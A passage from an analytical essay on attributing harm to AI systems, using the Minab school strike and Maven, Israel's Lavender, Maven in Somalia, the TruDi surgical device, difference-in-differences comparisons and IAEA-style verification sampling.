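If the insurer's error rate is the same at both hospitals, the narrower bounds apply to both, even though the second hospital's patients win far more of their appeals. The comparison fails if the insurer knows which hospital always appeals and is more careful with its patients. The error rate would then be higher at the second hospital, and its own appeals could not show by how much.

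## Separating the AI system's errors from those of people and data

A successful appeal shows that a refusal was wrong, but not whether the software, the medical records or the doctor caused the mistake. The same uncertainty affects *a*, the attributable share, for any harm in which an AI system played a part. It is especially large for air strikes, because many people are involved before a missile reaches its target.

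Intelligence agencies supply records of what a building is or who a person is. Software turns these records into recommendations and displays them on a screen that may not show how old a record is. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation, under a policy on how many civilian deaths the force will accept. A civilian can die because the data, the model, the interface or the officer failed, or because the policy allowed the death even though all of them worked as intended.

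Suppose a force considers 1,000 possible targets, and some of them are civilian buildings that old records describe as military.

| | Candidates with a wrong record | Share of these that the software recommends | Share of those that officers approve | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records | 8% | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| Poor software | 2% | 100% | 25% | 5 |
| Poor review | 2% | 25% | 100% | 5 |

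An outsider who counts mistaken strikes finds five in every case, although each calls for a different remedy.

A mistaken strike can also have more than one cause, so the causes' shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that in 50 of 100 mistaken strikes, either an up-to-date record or a proper check of the AI system's recommendation would have prevented the harm. In another 30 only the record would have helped, and in the last 20 only the check. Bad records then account for 80% of the strikes and unchecked recommendations for 70%. Showing that old data caused a strike therefore does not rule out the AI system as another cause, which many people arguing about the Minab school strike have missed.

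### The school strike in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. The reported toll of at least 175 would make it the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) noted in a letter demanding the full investigation.

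Outside investigators could not reach the site, and Iran shut down the internet that day. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* draws on satellite images, videos and interviews, including some with people in touch with the victims' families. Reporters found damage to at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a Revolutionary Guards base. The school building had once belonged to the base.

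Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* gives the evidence on who hit the school. Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and munitions experts judged that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have these missiles. The video shows the base rather than the school, but it is hard to believe that a different force hit the same compound on the same morning. President Trump blamed Iran, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

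Iranian state media soon gave a death toll of 168 but published no list of names. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public material and named 157 of them, 123 children and 34 adults. It estimates the total at between 157 and 168, so early counts of 168 children were too high. The number of missiles is still disputed. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two hits on the school, an article in Just Security describes three on the compound, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school.

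Satellite images also show the mistake was avoidable. By 2018 the building had its own entrances, brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had a website and a Google Maps entry. Public evidence could establish that the US had bombed a recognisable school, but only insiders could explain how the school got onto a target list.

### Maven's part in the strike

Many people first blamed Claude, the language model inside Palantir's targeting aid, the Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude is only one component of Maven. Incident databases differed in how firmly they blamed the software. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry of 13 March with an AI-generated summary, stated as fact that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the deaths. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* described the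 targeting system only as reportedly implicated and mentioned possible reliance on outdated data. An analyst who relied on the OECD entry would have counted Minab as an AI error months before there was good evidence.

The New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that officers at US Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military was still examining whether AI was to blame, according to Futurism's summary. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the newspaper's report that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. According to the same article, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on "an AI-generated target list", so accounts of the inquiry differed.

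*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the staff who compile target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple web search could have revealed the school. That may be true, but it doesn't show what Maven did. Much of the article also describes how the US normally selects targets, not how it selected this one.

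Later reports explained why the data were wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

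In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg published the most detailed account on 18 September. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg's reporters. They said staff had entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guards facility, into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the software. They expected it to point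 out outdated records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile if both concern Maven. In one, officials ignored warnings about old intelligence, while in the other, users trusted the software to catch such problems and it did not. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in a different program or if different people saw them. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, but they too were anonymous. Military officials also have an obvious interest in blaming a supplier, as the supplier does in blaming the data. The claim that Maven recommended the site is firmer than the claim about over-reliance, because Palantir did not deny the recommendation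 in its reported reply.

#### What would have happened without Maven

Without Maven, the building would still have had the wrong label, and planners might have chosen it anyway. The US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map. But the attack might have come later without Maven, because the software cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Iran ordered all its schools to close at 10:15 that morning, at about the time of the strike. If slower planning had moved Minab to the second day, the school would probably have been empty when the missiles hit.

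Maven can also be compared with a better version of itself. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. If the feature would have flagged the Minab record, its absence was one cause of the deaths, even if the strike would also have happened with no AI. Human checks were missing too. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.

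Just Security's analysis suggests that Maven may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence", which would have contributed to the deaths at Minab even if the software never misidentified anything. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target as a narrow question. At Minab it probably did not, since people had mislabeled the building years earlier. The public evidence does not settle the separate question of whether the children would have lived without Maven.

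Test scores for Maven do not help separate its errors from those of people and data in the Minab case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those scores are old, and they measure how well the software recognises things in images, whereas by every account the Minab error was in a database entry.

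One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets does not give an error rate either, because outsiders would probably not have heard about a strike on a disused warehouse whose label was just as outdated.

#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's own report could answer some of these questions. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command then held on to it. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

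In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on 23 October, with no release date. The report appears to have remained unpublished in early December, so outsiders still lacked an official account of what Maven recommended, what its users saw and which checks they skipped.

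### Lavender

Intelligence officers have described Israel's Lavender system in more detail than anyone has described Maven, but the army disputes what the system is. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six of these officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

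According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. That is a false discovery rate of about 10%, or about 3,700 people if the rate held for all 37,000 on the list. If the sample had 300 names, the margin of sampling error is plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

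Chance is a smaller worry than the sample's use of a link to Hamas as its standard, which is looser than being a fighter, and the fact that no outsider has examined the sample. The officers also said that the number of suspects depended on where the army set the minimum score, which changed over time. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower minimum then added 17,000 more, 30% of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list would be (2,000 + 5,100) / 37,000, or 19%, even though the original check was sound.

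According to the officers, the human check often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. Such a check would catch almost none of the men the software had wrongly marked. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Those deaths would result from policy even if every name on the list were correct.

The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Optum similarly argues that nH Predict only guides the doctors who decide on coverage. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since software that combines several sources into a score could also be called a database. But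 the attribution of errors depends on how much the analysts checked. If they studied every case afresh, a wrongly chosen target was their mistake too, and the error rate among people attacked could be well below that of the list. The two rates would be similar if analysts spent only 20 seconds on each case.

### The civilian share of deaths in Gaza

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of 47,653 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17% of the dead, which implies that 83% were civilians.

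The journalists treated the 83% civilian share as a minimum because the ministry's count of deaths was probably too low, which later estimates also suggest. But 83% would be too high if the army had killed many fighters it never identified by name. Some Israeli officials had publicly put the number of dead militants at 20,000, which would make the civilian share 62%. The army did not dispute the article's figures when +972 Magazine and Local Call first asked about them, but it later told The Guardian that they were incorrect, without specifying which.

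It is tempting to take the 83% as proof that Lavender's 90% accuracy was false. A simple calculation shows why it is not. Suppose each strike kills one intended target and an average of *b* civilian bystanders, and let *e* be the share of intended targets who were really civilians. Each strike then kills 1 + *b* people, of whom *e* + *b* are civilians on average, so

civilian share = (*e* + *b*) / (1 + *b*).

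Many combinations of *e* and *b* give a civilian share of 83%.

| Wrongly identified targets (*e*) | Bystanders killed per strike (*b*) | Civilian deaths from strikes on the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 60% |
| 83% | 0 | 100% |

The last column includes bystanders because they would not have died if the army had not attacked the wrong person. It assumes that these strikes kill as many bystanders as any others, so each value is *e* divided by the civilian share. The same 83% could therefore result from perfect identification with very permissive rules on bystanders, or from terrible identification with careful rules.

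In this model, the figure implies that *b* is at most 4.9, so strikes did not kill 15 or 20 bystanders on average, regardless of how many the army permitted.

Measuring *b* separately, for example from case files on individual strikes, would in principle reveal *e*, since

*e* = civilian share − *b* × (1 − civilian share).

If *b* is 4, a civilian share of 80% gives an *e* of 0%, 83% gives 15%, and 86% gives 30%. Nobody knows the civilian share to within three percentage points, so even a perfect count of bystanders would leave the identification error very uncertain.

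The model also leaves out much of the war. Many people in Gaza died from shelling, gunfire or attacks on buildings, not from strikes on a particular person. Some strikes killed several fighters, and others missed the intended target and killed only bystanders. Even a reliable value of *e* would cover both targets the software suggested and targets people chose without Lavender.

### Records that would separate the causes

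Operators hold most of the evidence that could settle these questions. For Minab, four kinds of record would be particularly useful.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Maven's logs | Which data it used, how it ranked the site and whether users saw a warning |
| Earlier target lists | Whether planners had already chosen the site for the first day without Maven |
| Rejected recommendations | How often officers turned down a target, and why |
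| Other mistaken strikes | Whether errors were concentrated at sites that had changed use since the last update |

Rejected recommendations matter because outsiders see only the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose systems A and B each recommend 1,000 targets and each lead to ten mistaken strikes. System A recommends 50 wrong targets and officers stop 40 of them, while system B recommends ten and officers stop none. System A's software is wrong five times as often, but its officers are much more careful. Records of rejections need to include the reasons, since an officer may also turn down a valid target because no suitable weapon is available.

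Outsiders can sometimes study the pattern of errors without the operator's help. The officers who described Lavender said that it wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. If one of these features is much more common among the software's errors than among human ones, its frequency can provide an estimate of *a*. Let *m* be the share of the software's errors that have the feature, *h* the share of human errors that have it, and *x* the share among all known errors. If each error has a single source, then

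*a* = (*x* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Suppose second-hand phones explain 70% of the software's errors and 10% of human ones, and investigators find them in 8 of 20 wrongful killings. The estimate of *a*, the software's share of these killings, is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), or 50%. With 20 cases, the 95% interval is about 15% to 90%. The 70% and 10% would have to come from tests or from insiders. The method also cannot handle a case like Minab, where one error passed from people to software and back to people.

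Some errors are easier to trace. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a shipment of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. If no earlier record contains the claim, it probably came from the chatbot. The Minab label, however, had been in American databases for years before Maven processed it.

The Pentagon could test one explanation by running Palantir's new checking feature on the data that Maven held on 28 February. If the feature flagged the school, this would show that a software check could have given officers a reason to stop. The test would not show whether they would have acted on the warning, which is why the conflict between the CNN and Bloomberg accounts matters.

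## Comparing harm before and after a system is introduced

Outsiders without logs like Maven's can still check whether the rate of harm changed when a system was introduced. They need little more than a start date and counts of harms and uses before and after it. The weakness of this comparison is that other things change at the same time.

Suppose an insurer introduces an AI system in its northern region, and wrongful refusals there rise from 4 to 6 per 100 claims. The system seems to have added 2. But in the southern region, where staff still decide every claim themselves, the rate rose from 4 to 5 over the same months, perhaps because head office told everyone to cut costs. If the north would have followed the south, its rate would have reached 5 anyway, and the system added only 1:

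effect = (6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It also gives an estimate of *a*, the attributable share. The system caused 1 of the 6 wrongful refusals per 100 claims, so *a* is about 17%, half the estimate from the simple comparison.

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the system, the rate in the north would have changed by the same amount as the rate in the south. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the north without the system. An analyst can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, but something else could still have affected only the north in the month the system arrived.

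The assumption that both regions would have changed alike without the system is also ambiguous if they start at different levels. Suppose the rate rose from 8 to 10 in the south, which didn't have the system, and from 4 to 6 in the north, which did. The southern rate rose by 2 points, or 25%. If the northern rate would also have risen by 2 points without the system, the system had no effect. If it would have risen by 25%, to 5, the system added 1 point.

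Subtracting the southern trend does not correct for a change in recording that affects only the north. For example, the new software might send northern patients a letter explaining how to appeal, which could raise the share of wrongful refusals that come to light from 50% to 75%. If the true northern rate stayed at 8, the recorded rate would then rise from 4 to 6.

Chance affects this estimate more than a simple comparison of two rates, because the estimate combines four. With 1,000 claims in each region and period, the 95% interval for an estimated effect of 1 percentage point runs from −1.6 to 3.6. With 10,000 claims in each, it runs from 0.2 to 1.8.

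### Project Maven in Somalia

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a before-and-after analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where the US has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab since 2007. Shabibi claims that civilian harm rose after the military introduced Project Maven, and that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

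Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the article. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the civilian death counts for the two years on either side. Maven at that time was mainly software for spotting people and vehicles in aerial footage, so the analysis is a poor guide to the much broader system that the US used against Iran.

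| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

#### Whether civilian harm rose

In Airwars' figures, total deaths clearly rose, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

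The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is much weaker. The shares in the table correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 17, so it could easily be due to chance.

One disputed case near the start date could change the result. On 6 December 2017 an explosion in the village of Illimey killed five civilians, according to Amnesty International, which considered a US strike the most plausible cause. US Africa Command denied striking there. If Airwars counted these five deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one would cut the rise in deaths per strike from 32% to 5%. If Airwars counted them in the earlier period, moving them to the later one would increase the rise to 72%.

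The size of the rise also depends on who counted. The Illimey case comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia*, an earlier log of US strikes. The Bureau recorded 49 strikes and between 3 and 20 civilian deaths across 2016 and 2017, then 97 strikes and between 2 and 17 civilian deaths across 2018 and 2019. On these counts, strikes nearly doubled but civilian deaths did not rise.

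Airwars later took over the Bureau's data. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars' count of acknowledged US attacks since 2007 was 40% higher than the Bureau's. Airwars' list is therefore probably more complete, but it may also include more doubtful cases. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, cases graded "fair" or "confirmed" account for at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007. The analysis has at least 104 deaths in only four years, so it seems to include cases with lower grades.

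#### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer had to clear strikes with the White House or follow an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The next month, the general in charge of Africa Command said he would keep the near-certainty rule anyway. But Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing a target had "changed dramatically". Both accounts could be true if commanders stayed cautious about bystanders but became less strict about who counted as a fighter.

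At least one fatal error in the later period fits that description. In April 2018 an American strike killed a woman and a child whom the strike team had mistaken for an adult man. The Intercept (2023) reported that the team operated under the loosened rules.

Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, which reproduces the Bureau's old articles, shows that the number of strikes also started rising in July 2017, before Maven arrived. The Bureau's counts work out to about 11 strikes a year from January 2016 to June 2017, and about 70 a year from July to November 2017. It recorded 45 strikes in 2018 and 52 in 2019. An analyst can run a placebo test by repeating the comparison with a false start date. Using July 2017 as the start date produces a sixfold jump in strikes that Maven cannot have caused.

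Deaths may also have started to rise early. Airwars lists at least 19 civilian deaths between August and October 2017, although ten of them happened in a ground raid by Somali and American troops. If the analysis's total of 25 includes all 19, about three-quarters of the "before" deaths came after the rule change.

Changes in reporting could bias the comparison in either direction. In November 2017 Africa Command gave the Bureau a list of strikes it had not previously announced, at least seven of them since July. It now announces almost all its air strikes. If harmless strikes were more likely to go unrecorded in the earlier period, Airwars' figure of 1 in 7 for that period is too high, and the true rise in the harmful share was larger. But Airwars launched its own Somalia database only in February 2020 and got much of its information on strikes before 2019 from the Bureau. If it searched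 local sources more thoroughly for the later strikes, some of the rise is due to better recording.

Comparisons with recent years will be even harder. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). A fall in officially acknowledged deaths since then therefore can't be used to judge the accuracy of the strikes.

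#### Whether Maven reduced harm

Shabibi's second claim is true of these data, which show no sign that Maven protected civilians. But even if Maven had protected them, the data would probably not show it, because the effect of the looser rules is unknown.

| Assumed effect of everything except Maven | Harmful strikes expected without Maven | Observed | Implied effect of Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 20% | 6 points more |
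| Share rises by 40% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Share doubles | 28% | 20% | 8 points fewer |

Civilian deaths per strike can roughly double without AI. In Iraq and Syria, Airwars counted nearly 50% more coalition strikes in 2017 than in 2016 and 215% more civilian deaths, so deaths per strike about doubled. Maven arrived there only in December 2017. The fighting had moved into crowded cities that year, which was not the case in Somalia, so the comparison is imperfect.

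The sample is also too small. Even if Maven had halved the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 7% and nothing else had changed, an analyst would need about 300 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Outsiders also do not know which strikes used Maven. If it assisted a fifth of the later strikes and cut the share of those that caused harm from 20% to 10%, the share for all later strikes would fall only to 18%, a drop too small to notice. Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and that this makes it almost impossible to draw conclusions about AI's role from a large sample.

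Individual disclosures come late or depend on the military's word. Shabibi describes a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, that a commander ordered after Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The strike killed two farm workers and maimed a third, though the military rejected the survivor's claim. Manson's book revealed Maven's role only in 2026. After a February 2024 strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication anyone had used AI, a statement outsiders had no means of checking.

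Maven's advocates, like its critics, lack evidence from Somalia for their claims. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but a lack of evidence that Maven caused harm in Somalia does not support that statement.

Maven could have increased civilian deaths without making any strike less accurate, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. If it led to more strikes, some of the extra deaths were due to Maven, and dividing by the number of strikes hides them. An analyst should compare deaths per strike to assess accuracy and deaths per month to assess Maven's total effect. The Bureau's figures suggest that most of the acceleration in strikes came before Maven, but they don't show whether the pace would have lasted without it.

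Yemen is a weak comparison group for Somalia because its trend was not parallel, even though the rule change of March 2017 also applied to parts of Yemen. American strikes in Yemen rose from 38 in 2016 to about 125 in 2017, and the surge began within a month of the new rules, compared with four months in Somalia. US forces may also have used Maven in Yemen, in which case it would not be a comparison group.

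### The TruDi surgical navigation system

Medical devices have a clearer start date and a public database of reports, the FDA's MAUDE. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports on the TruDi Navigation System before and after its makers added AI. Surgeons use TruDi during sinus operations to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The AI software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

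| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About three years | About four years, to late 2025 |
| Reports of malfunctions and injuries | 8 | at least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 25 |
| People injured | 1 | at least 10 |

Reports per year rose about ninefold. If the reports are independent events, the 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 5 to 19, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Injuries per year rose about 7.5-fold, but this result is less conclusive because the earlier period had only one injury, and the interval runs from 1.1 to more than 300.

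Reuters could not report the number of operations. TruDi was a new product in the first period, and hospitals may have used it far more in the second. If surgeons performed 12.5 times as many TruDi operations after the AI was introduced as before, reports per operation did not change. If they performed three times as many, reports per operation roughly quadrupled. The manufacturer could presumably estimate the number of operations from its sales figures.

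Injuries made up one in eight reports before the AI was introduced and about one in ten afterwards. This share would stay roughly constant if use grew, but also if the software made every kind of problem more common, so it cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

Reporting habits may also have changed. In 2024 Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson unit that sold the product, and the new owner may report more or fewer minor faults. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports on one incident, that reports often lack detail, and that the reports alone are not enough to assign blame.

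Integra said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that it sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The first claim is correct about the reports as a group, but most of the injury reports allege more specifically that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. That would be a failure of the navigation system, though it could come from the tracking hardware, the original software or the new AI.

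Two patients who had strokes are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not enough to separate the device's contribution from the surgeon's.

The start date is also inexact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* dates the public announcement of the AI to October 2021 and one of the two operations to June 2022. Hospitals may have installed the new software at different times, so an early report from the second period could be about a machine that still ran the old version.

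A comparison group could remove some of these doubts. If reports on rival sinus navigation systems without AI also rose ninefold, the cause was probably a change in reporting or in surgery. Reuters cites a comparison across devices by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But AI devices may differ from others in many ways besides the AI, and this comparison has no "before" period in which to check for such differences.

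### Rollouts that give better evidence

When a system is introduced in different places at different times, researchers can make several before-and-after comparisons instead of one. Here are wrongful refusals per 100 claims for an insurer with three regions.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (system from summer) | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| South (system from autumn) | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| West (no system) | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

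In summer the northern rate rose by 1.5 and the other two by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 1. In autumn the southern rate rose by 1.5 and the western rate by 0.5, so the estimate is again 1. A new cost-cutting policy could explain one of these increases, but it is unlikely to have started in each region in the same season as the software.

A comparison region gives a misleading baseline if the system's effect there is still growing. In autumn the northern rate rose by another 1.5, perhaps because staff had begun to trust the software more. An analyst who compared the two regions that season would subtract the north's rise of 1.5 from the south's equal rise and wrongly conclude that the system had no effect.

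As far as outsiders know, Maven's rollout was not staggered, because by Manson's account it reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month. TruDi's rollout may have been staggered. If the manufacturer released each hospital's installation date and number of operations, hospitals that upgraded late could serve as the comparison group for those that upgraded early.

The reason some sites got the system first can also bias the comparison. If an insurer starts with the region where errors have just jumped, the rate there will probably fall back whether or not the software helps, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The comparison is most reliable when the first sites are chosen by lottery or for a reason unrelated to their error rates, such as the expiry date of an old software contract. Otherwise, an analyst can compare them with other sites that have a similar size,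 mix of cases and earlier trend in errors.

Analysts can also compare harm before and after a system is suddenly withdrawn. If a court order or an outage removes the system overnight, staff, patients and rules stay the same for a while, and harm that the system caused should drop. A withdrawal that follows a scandal is weaker evidence, since the operator probably tightened other checks too. Fully automated decisions at Michigan's unemployment agency ended in August 2015. An analyst could compare the share of wrong fraud findings just before and just after that change, but only if someone had also reviewed a sample of the later findings.

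For military systems, the most useful disclosure would be a list of which strikes the software assisted. An analyst could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same region and month, under the same rules. Commanders might still use the software mainly where targets are hard to find, so the list would also need to record the type of target and how many civilians lived nearby.

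## What arms-control verification offers

Any list of strikes Maven assisted would come from the US military, and outsiders would need a way to check it. Arms-control inspectors have long faced the same problem in verification, which means finding out whether a state is keeping to an agreement. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors compare a sample of the declared items with what is there. Sensors, satellites and intelligence agencies are used to look for anything the state left out.

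The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks civilian nuclear material that a state could turn into weapons. In 2024, by its own count, it applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three sources of information for IAEA verification. States submit reports, including an itemised list of the material at each facility with its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors take their own measurements. Analysts add news reports, scientific papers, photographs and information that states volunteer about one another. A state that lies in its reports has to make the lie consistent with the other two sources, and Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the system work.

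### How many items to inspect

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they pick items at random. Suppose a facility declares N items, d of them are false, and an inspector checks n. The chance that a particular false item escapes the sample is 1 − n/N, and the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If β is the largest acceptable chance of missing them all, the inspector needs

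n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 falsified records among 1,000, β is 0.05 and

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259.

The formula is an approximation, because each false item the sample misses makes it slightly less likely that the sample will miss the next one. The exact answer here is 258. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA's formula never overstates the required sample size by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

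The IAEA derives d from the harm it wants to prevent. It assumes 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. If each can in a store holds 0.8 kg, a state would have to empty ten to get that much. It could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. A sample of 30 would then very probably include one of them, but the inspector would need a much more precise instrument to detect the missing tenth. Inspectors therefore make quick checks on many items and precise measurements on a few.

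In practice, some cans hold more than others. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when a state empties as few cans as possible. If the five fullest cans hold 8 kg between them, the number emptied (d) falls from 10 to 5, and the sample has to grow from 259 to 451 cans.

| Declared records | False records | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
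|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 25,887 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

Sampling is good at exposing widespread falsification but poor at finding a few false entries in a large file. An operator who falsifies 1% of 100,000 records runs a serious risk of being caught by a sample of 300, but one who hides only ten deaths among those records does not.

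The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they see. If they recognise only 80%, the sample in the first example has to grow from 259 to 324.

An inspector who checks 259 of 1,000 records and finds none false can be fairly confident that fewer than ten of the 1,000 are false, but not that none are. NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, likewise states in its guidance on inspecting imported plants that sampling can show that a pest infestation is below some level, but never that it is absent.

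The test also doesn't give an error rate for an AI system. An insurer's log could accurately record 1,000 refusals even if 200 of them were wrong. Estimating the error rate requires comparing the sampled decisions with the right answers, as in a random check of unappealed denials. A regulator could run the test and make this comparison on one visit.

### Looking for what a state left out

Inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so even a large sample cannot include a facility that is missing from the list. They need other evidence to find undeclared facilities. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020, and said that Iran had tried to clean up those places.

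The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect this difference. For 2024, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA), the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. For another 61 of them, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

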